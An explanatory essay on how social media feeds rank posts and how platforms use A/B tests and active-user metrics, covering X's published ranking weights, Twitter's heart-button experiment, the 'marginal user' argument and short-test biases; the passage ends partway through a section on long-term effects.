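# How optimising social media feeds for user growth affects the quality of interaction

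## How does a feed choose its posts, and how do platforms test a change?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X (Twitter until 2023). The simplest kind is chronological and shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed by default. Their software predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger over each available post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Researchers call this engagement-based ranking, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent looking. A ranked feed usually also includes recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow.

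The companies constantly adjust these feeds and use experiments to decide on many of the changes. A random sample of users gets the new version while a comparison group keeps the old one, and if the sample uses the service more, the company tends to keep the new version. Critics say that years of such decisions have made the platforms worse places to talk to people. That criticism combines three claims: that a change raised usage, that the company adopted it for that reason, and that it lowered the quality of interaction. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can adopt a change for raising usage without the change harming conversation.

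### From a few thousand posts to a few dozen

X's process for choosing posts is easy to follow because the company has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023 and far more fully in August 2026. In *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*, Tsai quotes the engineers' 2023 outline, in which the system fetches candidate posts from several sources, ranks each one with a machine-learning model, and then applies rules and filters. The current system has more parts but roughly the same structure.

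A feed starts by gathering candidate posts. In the README file that accompanied the code in May 2026, X lists two main sources. Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has responded to before. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates each time it builds a feed from scratch.

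The feed removes some of these posts immediately. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, posts containing words the user has muted, and posts more than 48 hours old. The walkthrough, however, reports different age limits for different sources.

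Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability of about sixty outcomes for each remaining post, such as the user liking it, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, following or muting its author, or reporting it. It learns to make these estimates from data, not from rules that people write. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stressed this about the 2023 release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He wrote that the models learn from records of how users engaged with earlier posts, and that Twitter could not release the models or the records without exposing private data. An outsider with the code therefore cannot work out why a particular person saw a particular post.

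The system next combines the estimates into one score per post and adjusts it. To keep one author from crowding the top, it lowers the scores of their later posts. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, the fourth 34%, and any after that at least 25%. The system also cuts the score of every post by 25%, except original posts from accounts the user follows. To help new authors get seen, it can raise one post with few views from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Finally, it spreads similar posts apart.

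Fifty posts remain after these steps, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that fail a second set of checks for spam, abuse, malicious links and similar problems. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Software then inserts the advertisements, sometimes reordering posts to fit them.

The order matters because people do not read to the bottom. In January 2026, the trade publication Social Media Today reported that the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, ten at a time, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. The order of the posts was rotated between participants. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection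 by about 40%, although participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices and rated the posts no differently for relevance, trustworthiness or quality. The study used static pictures and stated choices, so the figure may not carry over to a live feed, though the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

### Adding up the score

The scoring step is a weighted sum. Write p for the predicted probability of an action and w for the weight that the company attaches to it:

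score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

The model estimates the probabilities, and people at the company set the weights. They change the weights often, which is why Twitter kept them outside the main code in 2023 and had to publish them separately. Narayanan thought that this small file was the most important part of the release, and that no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

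The file changed within days. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* describes the first version, in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered for 75. The replacement, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists it, had 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to the profile of a tweet's author. (Readers of the code also passed around a quite different set of numbers, which Tsai reproduces, with 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply. Those are not the weights of the main ranking model.)

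Suppose the next post a user sees could be either a friend's holiday photo or a provocative opinion about the city's cyclists. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the weights are 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author answers.

| Post | Like | Reply | Reply that the author answers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.24 |
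| Opinion about cyclists | 4% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.86 |

The photo's score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 + 75 × 0.001 = 0.10 + 0.0675 + 0.075, or about 0.24. The opinion's score is 0.02 + 0.54 + 0.30 = 0.86. The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the opinion scores about three and a half times as high. Even without the author's answers, the opinion would score higher, at 0.56 to the photo's 0.17. With these weights, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to a post's score as 27 points of like probability.

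A reply can be a congratulation, a useful correction or an insult. These affect the sum differently only to the extent that the model has learned to associate insults with blocks, mutes and reports, which carry negative weights.

### What the 2026 code contains

The 2023 weights are out of date. On 13 August 2026 X published the settings of its working system, including the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5, the same as quoting the post or sending it in a private message. Following the author had a weight of 4. The largest positive weight in the press accounts was 20, for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same figures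 as Antipov for all these positive weights. Antipov also lists negative weights of −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of -234. It multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.01 to the score and the possible report subtracts less than 0.005. People divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to explain the mistake.

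For the same reason, the weight on replies is an imperfect measure of what the company values. In a sample of American users on X in autumn 2024, replies made up only 6.8% of all likes, reposts and replies (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Part of a large weight on replies offsets their rarity. The rest is a choice, and it most affects posts that are far more likely than usual to get a reply, like the one about cyclists.

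Under the August weights for likes and replies alone, the opinion still ranks above the photo, by 0.22 to 0.125. Two further settings can together reverse the order. When the viewer and the author follow each other (are "mutuals"), the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20, which lifts the friend's photo to 0.20. If the opinion comes from a stranger, the 75% factor lowers its score to 0.165, below the photo's. Even without the boost for mutuals, the photo would rank higher if the viewer were about 0.2 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on the opinion than on the photo.

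What the ranking favours therefore depends on a few weights that the company can and does change overnight. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty for "not interested" has shrunk slightly since August, from 86 likes to 79, even though its weight is now further below zero. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. X's description says that predicted replies no longer count for such a post, but one switch is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force.

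The formula now also counts how long a user is predicted to look at a post. In 2023, Narayanan found no sign that Twitter predicted this, and he was glad, because people pause over many things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 settings add 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second, so five predicted seconds add as much as a 4% predicted chance of a like.

All of this describes published code, and outsiders cannot check that X's servers run the same code with the same settings. Several Slashdot commenters complained about this within hours.

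### Users, time and conversation

Companies look at usage to judge how well the feed as a whole is working, because they can't tell this from the scores of individual posts. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, Twitter's engineers justified ranking partly by saying that people had more conversations and were more likely to come back when the most relevant tweets came first.

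The standard way to measure whether people come back is to count active users. Daily active users are the distinct people who use a service at least once on a given day, and monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a month. Someone who glances at the app for thirty seconds counts as one daily active user, as does someone who spends three hours there and writes forty replies. Time spent is the total number of minutes across all users. Engagement depth is the average number of minutes, posts or replies per active user.

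Two services can match on total time and have little else in common:

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily active users | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Minutes per active user | 10 | 50 |
| Total minutes per day | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

An advertiser who wants to reach many different people might prefer service A, which has more users. Someone who wants long, continuing discussions with the same people would probably do better on service B, where each user spends more time. But the table doesn't show how that time is spent, and B's users might spend their fifty minutes watching videos without talking to anyone.

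Averages per person can also change when nobody's experience does. Suppose B attracts 50,000 newcomers who each spend two minutes a day on it, while its existing users carry on as before. Daily active users rise by a quarter, and minutes per active user fall from 50 to about 40, even though nobody is spending less time on the service. A fall in depth is evidence of harm only if the same people, or comparable groups, are doing less.

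Interaction quality is harder to define than any of these. Here it means the extent to which exchanges are civil, involve people the user knows or chose to follow, and are valued by the participants. An exchange can have some of these qualities without the others, as when strangers are civil or old friends enjoy being rude to each other. Researchers have measured interaction quality through surveys, software that rates the hostility of posts, and counts of who replies to whom, and a result on one measure need not hold on another. Servers log replies automatically, but finding out whether the two people valued the exchange requires asking them or judging the text.

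### One change, from idea to launch

Platforms normally use an A/B test to measure how a change affects the logged numbers. They give the change to one random group of users, withhold it from another, and compare the two. Because users are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in every other way that matters, so a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change.

In *Experiments*, Kenneth Kufluk, who worked on Twitter's website, describes the procedure using a change from 2015, when Twitter renamed "favorites" as "likes" and replaced the star icon with a heart. The underlying feature stayed the same, and on the servers they were still named "favorites".

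The team started from the hypothesis that people would press the new button at least as often as the old one. A drop would probably have ended the project, because Twitter already regarded favorites as closely tied to the number of people using the service. The interface team was therefore tracking button presses partly as a proxy for active users. Kufluk gives three reasons for this link. People whose tweets collect favorites are more likely to return and tweet again. Each favorite also sends the author a notification, which draws them back. Finally, the ranking models use favorites to predict what people like, which should improve the feed and bring more people back.

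The engineers then added the new version to the code alongside the old one, with a feature switch to choose between them. A feature switch is a setting on the server that each user's app regularly checks, so the company can turn the heart on for some people and not for others without releasing new software. The company first gave the new version to only half its employees, because Kufluk had twice broken the old version and learned that someone needs to keep using it too.

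Twitter's experiment system, DDG (short for Duck-Duck-Goose), then assigned a small share of users to the heart and another share to the star. On a site as busy as Twitter, 5% of users usually came to a million people within a few days. Groups that large make very small effects detectable. If each group holds a million people and half of them are active on a given day, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points between the groups' shares of active users (the square root of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000). A true effect of 0.2 points, which no user or engineer could notice by looking at the site, would stand out clearly.

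The team collected data for about two weeks, then checked whether favorites had changed, by how much, and whether any other metric had worsened. If the results were poor, they could change the design and start again, sometimes with a new sample so that the first attempt did not affect the second. The whole cycle took little effort, and Kufluk says he sometimes went from an idea to a live experiment on real users in two days.

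After good results, the heart went to the remaining 90% of users, while the test continued with 5% in the treatment group and 5% on the old version. Kufluk calls this a holdback, though the term more often refers only to the group left on the old version. Continuing the test shows whether an effect lasts beyond the first fortnight. Withholding several changes from the same people can also show whether the gains add up. Two changes that each raise favorites by 10% sometimes raise them by only 10% together, rather than about 20%, because both prompt the same extra presses.

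(X's published ranking code has a related device, which sorts each pairing of a post and a viewer into one of a hundred fixed groups so that engineers can withhold a chosen percentage of pairings. In the August 2026 settings that percentage was zero.)

After a quarter or two, the team closed the holdback and recorded the difference as the change's "causal effect". This effect was usually on a key metric in the team's OKRs (objectives and key results), the targets that many technology companies set for each team. A measured rise therefore also counted as progress towards a goal the team had to report on. This can steer the product without anyone being cynical. If a designer has one idea that will move the metric and another that will make some conversations more pleasant in a way no log records, the designer has a good reason to build the first.

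Twitter launched the heart although some users did not want it. Favorites had "increased dramatically" with it, and according to Kufluk, "the metrics improvement was enough to launch."

Kufluk worked on the change, so his account is very direct evidence of the motive for it. It is weaker evidence that the heart increased usage. Users in the test pressed the button more, and Kufluk's three reasons make it plausible that more presses bring more visits, but he does not report that the heart itself added active users. Some of the extra presses may have come from the button's new meaning and not from people enjoying Twitter more, since a star can mean "I want to find this again" and a heart suggests affection. A two-week comparison can also miss slow effects and the influence that users in one group have on users in the other. The test could not have shown whether the heart made conversation on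 Twitter better or worse, because none of the measures Kufluk mentions records the quality of conversation. He does not say how many users disliked the change, or whether any of them tweeted less afterwards.

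## Why can occasional users decide the design for everyone?

When Twitter turned its star into a heart, the team hoped that more presses would bring more people to the service each day. A company that judges changes by its number of daily users pays most attention to people who might or might not open the app today, because those who already open it every day can add almost nothing to the total. Ivan Vendrov, a software engineer, made this argument in a 2023 essay, *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, to explain why popular apps seem to get worse while their makers spend ever more on them.

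Vendrov's opening example is the dating site OkCupid, which once matched people through long written profiles and hundreds of questions, and later came to resemble Tinder. He blames this change on the way consumer software makes money. Most apps charge everyone the same price, usually nothing, and earn from advertising, so a person who gets very little out of the app is still worth having. Managers therefore tell their teams to raise daily active users. Inverted Passion's *Making a product that Marl loves* quotes Vendrov's conclusion that a company with a billion users "doesn't actually care about its billion existing users" and concentrates on the marginal user, the next person who might join or stop using the product. Vendrov adds that neglected regulars eventually leave, but only after everyone on the team has been promoted.

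The essay calls this marginal user Marl and caricatures him as a man who gives an app about a second to catch his eye and can't cope with any control more complicated than scrolling. It offers no data, but the arithmetic behind its argument can be worked out exactly, and the argument is partly right.

### The arithmetic of a daily count

If each person has some probability p of opening the app on a given day, the expected number of daily active users is the sum of these probabilities. Someone with p = 0.10 could raise that total by up to 0.90 by opening the app every day, whereas someone with p = 0.98 could raise it by at most 0.02.

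How much of that room a small improvement fills depends on how people decide. Economists often assume a logistic choice. Let v be how attractive the app is to a person compared with whatever else they could be doing, and let chance events (a dull train journey, a busy afternoon) settle the close calls. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

and the slope of this curve is p(1 − p). A small improvement in v raises the person's chance of visiting by p(1 − p) times the improvement.

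| Chance of visiting today, p | Most the person can add, 1 − p | Response to a small improvement, p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

People who visit every other day are the most responsive. Someone who visits once in a hundred days responds as little as someone who misses one day in a hundred, so Marl isn't especially influential as an individual. Much of occasional users' influence comes from how many of them there are.

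In an invented service, 900,000 occasional users have p = 0.10, and 100,000 heavy users, who write 90% of the replies, have p = 0.98. If the company makes the app slightly better for everyone, the occasional users' response is 900,000 × 0.09 = 81,000 units and the heavy users' is 100,000 × 0.0196 = 1,960. The occasional users therefore contribute about 41 times as much to the change in the daily count.

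Suppose the company tests a change that the occasional users like and the heavy users don't. The occasional users' chance of visiting rises to 0.11, the heavy users' falls to 0.97, and the heavy users write 10% fewer replies per visit. These numbers and the starting total of a million replies a day are also invented.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occasional users active per day | 90,000 | 99,000 |
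| Heavy users active per day | 98,000 | 97,000 |
| **Daily active users** | **188,000** | **196,000** |
| Replies by occasional users | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Replies by heavy users | 900,000 | 802,000 |
| **Total replies** | **1,000,000** | **912,000** |

Daily active users rise by about 4% while replies fall by about 9%. A team whose target is daily active users would launch this change and report a success. It would still do so if heavy users reacted much more strongly, because their chance of visiting would have to fall to 0.89 to cancel the gain in daily users.

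The fall in replies comes almost entirely from the assumption that heavy users reply less on each visit. If they had kept replying at the old rate, the total would have stayed at about a million. So the example shows only that the number of active users can rise while conversation falls sharply. Experiments are needed to find out whether real changes have this effect.

### Whose benefit is it?

One objection is that occasional users' interests count too. They outnumber heavy users nine to one in the example, so a feed that suits them better may be the better feed overall. Joining earlier or writing more doesn't give heavy users a special right to the service.

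The objection is right in principle, but a count of active users doesn't give everyone equal weight either. A person benefits from an improvement only on the days they visit, so a small improvement is worth roughly p times its size to someone whose chance of visiting on a given day is p. The same improvement raises the daily count by p(1 − p) times its size. In effect, the count reduces the weight of each person's benefit by their chance of visiting anyway, which is 10% for the occasional user and 98% for the heavy user.

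In the example, this is enough to reverse the conclusion. Under the logistic formula, v rises by about 0.107 for each occasional user, who moves from 0.10 to 0.11, and falls by about 0.416 for each heavy user, who moves from 0.98 to 0.97. Weighting these changes by how often people visit gives a total daily gain of about 10,100 units for occasional users and a loss of about 40,500 for heavy users. The change attracts more people but does four times as much harm as good. If the heavy users had fallen only to 0.978, the gain and loss would have roughly cancelled.

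This calculation assumes that a unit of v is worth the same to everyone. It also takes a visit as evidence that the user benefits, though people who open an app out of habit might not think they do.

### Do companies reason like this?

Some of them do, at least when they decide whom to notify. Twitter named daily active users as one of two "highly important metrics" for its notifications, alongside the number of people who agree to receive them. At Instagram, Meta (2022) went further and built the 1 − p logic into its software. An earlier model had sent each daily digest of friends' stories to the people most likely to tap on it. Many of these people used Instagram a lot and would have seen the stories anyway. The engineers ran an experiment that dropped half of the eligible notifications at random, and used the results to estimate, for each person,

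value of sending = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

For someone with a 98% chance of being active without the notification, the increase can't exceed 0.02. Instagram then sent only the notifications with the highest values, which cut the volume substantially with no drop in engagement. *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization* describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 100 million daily users. The system raised daily active users by 0.5%, or at least half a million people a day.

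Heavy Instagram users benefited from mattering little to the user count, because they got fewer interruptions from notifications. Instagram could treat them differently because each notification goes to one person.

The language-learning app Duolingo used the same metric but reached the opposite conclusion, choosing to focus on people who already used the app. Its analysts simulated how daily active users would respond if each of several rates, such as the rate at which lapsed learners return, grew by 2% a month. Raising the rate at which current users come back had the largest effect, and the company assigned a team to work on it.

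Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the effects of a 2% increase in every rate, because that increase isn't equally easy to achieve for every group. In the invented example, raising p by 2% would add 1,960 daily users among the heavy users and 1,800 among the occasional ones, so the heavy users would add more here too. But their p would have to rise from 0.98 to 0.9996, which on the logistic scale is nearly 180 times as large an improvement as raising the occasional users' p from 0.10 to 0.102. The rate for Duolingo's current users presumably had more room to rise.

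Loyal users can matter most to a service's user count in several years' time, even though they hardly affect tomorrow's. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that new users join at a steady rate and that existing users leave for good, less often if its recommendations suit them. In the long run, the number of users equals the arrival rate divided by the leaving rate. Cutting a group's monthly leaving rate by two percentage points therefore eventually makes the group about 5% larger if the rate was 40%, but doubles the group if the rate was 4%. In Ma's example, a new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations by 75% for the group previously served badly and lowers it by 6.25% for the group previously served well. The user population rises at first, then settles about 3.5% below where it began.

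### A model with a design dial

Apoorva Lal, a data scientist, turned Vendrov's essay into a formal economic model in 2025. Its historical example is Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The regulars taught their customs to a batch of new students each September, until the internet provider AOL began bringing in newcomers all year round in 1993.

People in the model differ in two ways. Attachment, A, is what a person gets from belonging to a service with a particular character, regardless of how long they spend there. Appetite, b, is what they get from time spent using it. The company sets a price and also a design dial, s, which runs from a niche product at 0 to a mass-market one at 1. Turning the dial up makes the service less distinctive and more absorbing. In simplified form, with notation that is not Lal's own, a person who spends h hours a week on the service gets

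A(1 − s) + b(1 + s)h − h²/2 − price

where h²/2 is the growing cost of attention. The best number of hours is b(1 + s). Putting that back into the formula leaves A(1 − s) + ½[b(1 + s)]² − price, and the person joins if this is at least zero. Because appetite is squared, turning up the dial does far more for someone with a large appetite than for someone with a small one.

Lal assumes that most people are either "hobbyists", who have high attachment and low appetite, or "normies", who have low attachment and high appetite. Suppose a hobbyist has A = 10 and b = 2, a normie has A = 1 and b = 4, and the price is 10.

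| | Value before price | Joins? | Hours if they join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist, dial at 0 | 12 | Yes | 2 |
| Mass-market user, dial at 0 | 9 | No | 4 |
| Hobbyist, dial at 0.5 | 9.5 | No | 3 |
| Mass-market user, dial at 0.5 | 18.5 | Yes | 6 |

With equal numbers of each type, turning the dial to 0.5 swaps one paying customer for another. Subscription income doesn't change, so the company has no reason to pay for the redesign. Advertising gives it a reason, because hours on the service rise from 2 to 6 per pair of people and each hour now earns money. If the company can raise its price, it has some reason to turn the dial even without advertising, because the mass-market user would pay up to 18.5, and advertising strengthens that reason.

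Pricing matters for the same reason. Lal argues that charging only by the hour would make the problem as bad as possible, since a hobbyist who rarely uses the service would bring in almost nothing. Lal also argues that adding a fixed fee to the hourly charge should reduce the problem, because the company could earn from hobbyists through the fee and from everyone else through the charge. This second point is less secure, because Lal argues it in words and an hourly charge, like advertising, makes each extra hour profitable. The *Inverted Passion* post reaches a related conclusion from the experience of building a personal-development app. It argues that a company can either charge enthusiasts a high price or sell a broad product to Marl. The app's company chose Marl because a high price wasn't possible in its market.

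Lal also expects the hobbyists to leave and form a market for a rival with a plainer design and no advertisements. The established company would see this happening but could win them back only by giving up most of its advertising income. The rival would face the same temptation once it grew.

The result depends on attachment and appetite being negatively correlated, an assumption that Lal says matters a great deal. If the attached person has the large appetite instead (A = 10 and b = 4, against A = 1 and b = 2), the two no longer swap places. With the dial at 0.5, the attached person stays, spends 6 hours instead of 4, and is better off. The other person stays out in both cases.

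On Twitter the correlation probably ran the other way. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *10% of Twitter Users Create 80% of the Tweets* quotes a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, in which 81% of the most active tenth of tweeters said they visited every day, compared with 47% of other users. Frequent posting isn't the same as attachment to a site's character, but Twitter's most prolific writers were probably not occasional users. Lal's assumption may better fit a specialist forum, where members visit to ask a question and then leave.

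Lal and Vendrov also mean different people by "the marginal user". Lal means someone who spends many hours on the service but would readily switch to a more absorbing one, while Vendrov means someone who hardly uses it. The difference is easy to miss in Marl, who is both impatient and constantly scrolling. A feed designed to bring a rare visitor back the next day may differ from one designed to keep a heavy user watching for a fourth hour.

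### Time, clicks and the people who turn up

The two kinds of marginal user correspond to two metrics, daily active users and total time. If the company tracks total time, people who stay longer count for more, so heavy users dominate. Suppose that in the invented service a heavy user's visit lasts 60 minutes and an occasional user's lasts 5. Heavy users then account for 93% of all minutes. The change that raised daily active users by 4% would lower total time by 0.2% if visits stayed the same length, and by about 9% if heavy users also shortened their visits by 10%. A company tracking total time would therefore drop the change, while one tracking daily active users would launch it.

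Increases in clicks also tend to be larger among heavy users. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that when a news service added personalised recommendations, the click rate rose by 9% among the least active users, 12% among the middle group and 21% among the most active. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), which describes a field experiment on a content platform, also found larger effects on clicks and viewing time among engaged users than among users in general. Someone who already visits daily can still click much more, even though they have little room to visit more often.

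Short A/B tests can tilt results further towards heavy users, who are more likely to visit while a test is running. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day and half of whom have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. A person with daily probability p of visiting appears in a test of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented service, heavy users are 10% of the population but would be 52% of the people in a one-day test and about 13% in a two-week test. *Improved prediction of future user activity in online A/B testing* (2024) also warns that active users are over-represented in the early days of an experiment. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting error is roughly inversely proportional to the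 length of the test, so doubling the length only halves the error.

This bias affects averages over the people who took part, such as clicks per participant. It doesn't cancel the weight that a count of active users gives to occasional visitors. Wang and colleagues assume that a change doesn't affect how often people visit, and they exclude social media because users there influence one another. They add that, in their experience, most experiments don't noticeably affect how often people visit. If that holds for feeds, platforms must judge many changes by clicks, time or something else, and Vendrov's argument applies only to the minority of changes that affect visits.

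Live tests don't include people who have yet to sign up. *Misadventures in experiments for growth* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) warns that the existing users in an experiment may not be the people a young product needs to attract. A company that wants new users therefore has to guess their tastes from the behaviour of its least committed current users.

### Who writes the posts?

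In the invented service, a tenth of users write 90% of the replies, which is close to what Twitter found about tweets. *Twitter is losing its most active users*, a Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post in October 2022, reports internal research showing that heavy tweeters were less than 10% of monthly users but produced 90% of tweets and half of the company's revenue. The research defined heavy tweeters as people who logged in six or seven days a week and tweeted about three or four times a week.

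Outside surveys give similar results. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets from that group. In 2021 Pew found that the most active quarter wrote 97%. On TikTok, the top quarter of adults made 98% of the public videos, and about half had never posted one (Pew Research Center, 2024). The figures are lower if researchers count only people who post. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) found that the top tenth of commenters wrote half of 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site.

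A few people seem to do most of the talking on almost any platform, so concentration by itself doesn't show that a feed has gone wrong. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly posts, likes and comments were spread on X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab, mostly by the engagement people received. Inequality stayed fairly stable over time within each platform, even though the platforms differed in size, subject and rules.

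Heavy users supply much of what occasional users come to see, which is a serious objection to treating active users as separate individuals who respond only to the design. In the invented example, the company gained 8,000 daily users and lost 88,000 replies. If the loss of replies later lowered the occasional users' chance of visiting from 0.11 to 0.101, it would wipe out the whole gain in daily users. A company that cared only about active users would then have a reason to look after its writers, provided it noticed the connection before they left.

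How much a decline in conversation reduces visits depends on what people come for. Someone who follows a football club's announcements may never notice that fewer strangers are arguing in the comments. TikTok has a large audience that mostly watches, and an app like that can lose much of its conversation without losing many visitors.

Not every reply is worth keeping. Kim and Noh trained a language model to label samples of the Naver comments, and it rated 61% of comments by the least active two-fifths of commenters as civil, against 44% for the most active tenth (excluding the top 1%) and 40% for the top 1%. Hateful comments, which attack social groups, made up 6% of the least active group's comments and 15% of the top 1%'s. The study doesn't show that frequent commenting makes people hostile, or that these commenters would be hostile anywhere other than under news stories. But a company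 that lost some of its busiest commenters might end up with a more pleasant site, though the improvement could be slight. If we apply Naver's rates for the top tenth and the least active commenters to the invented example, the civil share of replies rises only from 45.9% to 46.2%, while the number of civil replies falls by 8%.

Heavy users may also be less bothered by incivility. The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts* reports that frequent tweeters were twice as likely as others to have experienced abuse on the site, yet less likely to call incivility a major problem. Perhaps people who mind incivility more post less or stop posting.

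Heavy users influence the feed in a way that a count of active users doesn't capture. Ranking models learn from recorded behaviour, and heavy users produce most of the records. *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem* (Hindman, Lubin and Davis, 2022) studied activity on the 500 American Facebook pages with the most engagement. Its main finding, as reported in The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, was that 3% of 52 million users accounted for 52% of the likes, shares, reactions and comments. Facebook's ranking awarded posts points for these actions, so a small group had a large say in which posts other people saw. Occasional users can therefore decide which version of a feed the company launches, even though heavy users decide much of what appears at the top of it.

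### Newcomers and shared designs

Another defence of designing for occasional users is that they need more help. A chronological feed is empty for someone who follows nobody and has little in it for someone who follows a few quiet accounts. In the 2019 survey, the typical user in Twitter's most active tenth followed 456 accounts, compared with 74 for the typical user in the rest. Recommended posts can add more to the less active user's feed, and a newcomer who finds nothing to read has little reason to come back. Heavy users were once newcomers, so helping newcomers may also bring a service its future writers.

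That is a reason to recommend posts to newcomers, but it doesn't show that someone who follows 456 carefully chosen accounts should get the same mixture. A company could give the two people different feeds, just as Instagram sends them different numbers of notifications. Vendrov's argument works best for features that have to be the same for everyone, such as the name of a button, the screen the app opens on or the length of a post.

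Conversation is harder to tailor to each user than notifications are. A heavy user who keeps a chronological feed may still get fewer replies, because their friends' feeds now show more posts from strangers and fewer from the heavy user. The heavy user's own settings can't change what their friends see.

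## What does a short test of a feed change miss?

A/B tests compare individual users, so they are bad at measuring how a change to one person's feed affects that person's friends. They are also usually short, and can end before people change their habits or authors notice that different posts now do well.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and describe the usual practice in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, though social media companies can sometimes finish one in under a week. The companies care most about results over quarters or years but can't wait that long for every change, so they extrapolate from the short test.

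### Effects that take months to appear

A short-run metric can improve while the product gets worse. In an extreme case more than a decade ago, a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Bing's managers were judging progress by the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success.

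To explain the problem, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, split the monthly total into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Someone who has ten search sessions a month with two queries each makes 20 queries. If worse results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person later takes two of the ten sessions to another search engine, the total falls to 17.6. A two-week test would catch the rise but could easily miss the later fall. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended judging experiments mainly by sessions per user. Sigerson and colleagues summarise another Bing experiment, in which the company deliberately made results worse. Users first worked harder at their searches, then gradually came back less often.

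Time spent on a feed likewise depends on the number of visits and the minutes per visit. A feed that ranks friends' posts low could keep people scrolling for longer today but give them less reason to open the app next month.

Google has measured changes in users' habits separately from the immediate effect of a new design. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company studied "ads blindness", users' growing tendency to ignore ads after seeing poor ones. For about three months, one group of users saw a different selection of ads from the comparison group. Then both groups saw the same ads again. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from habits formed during the test.

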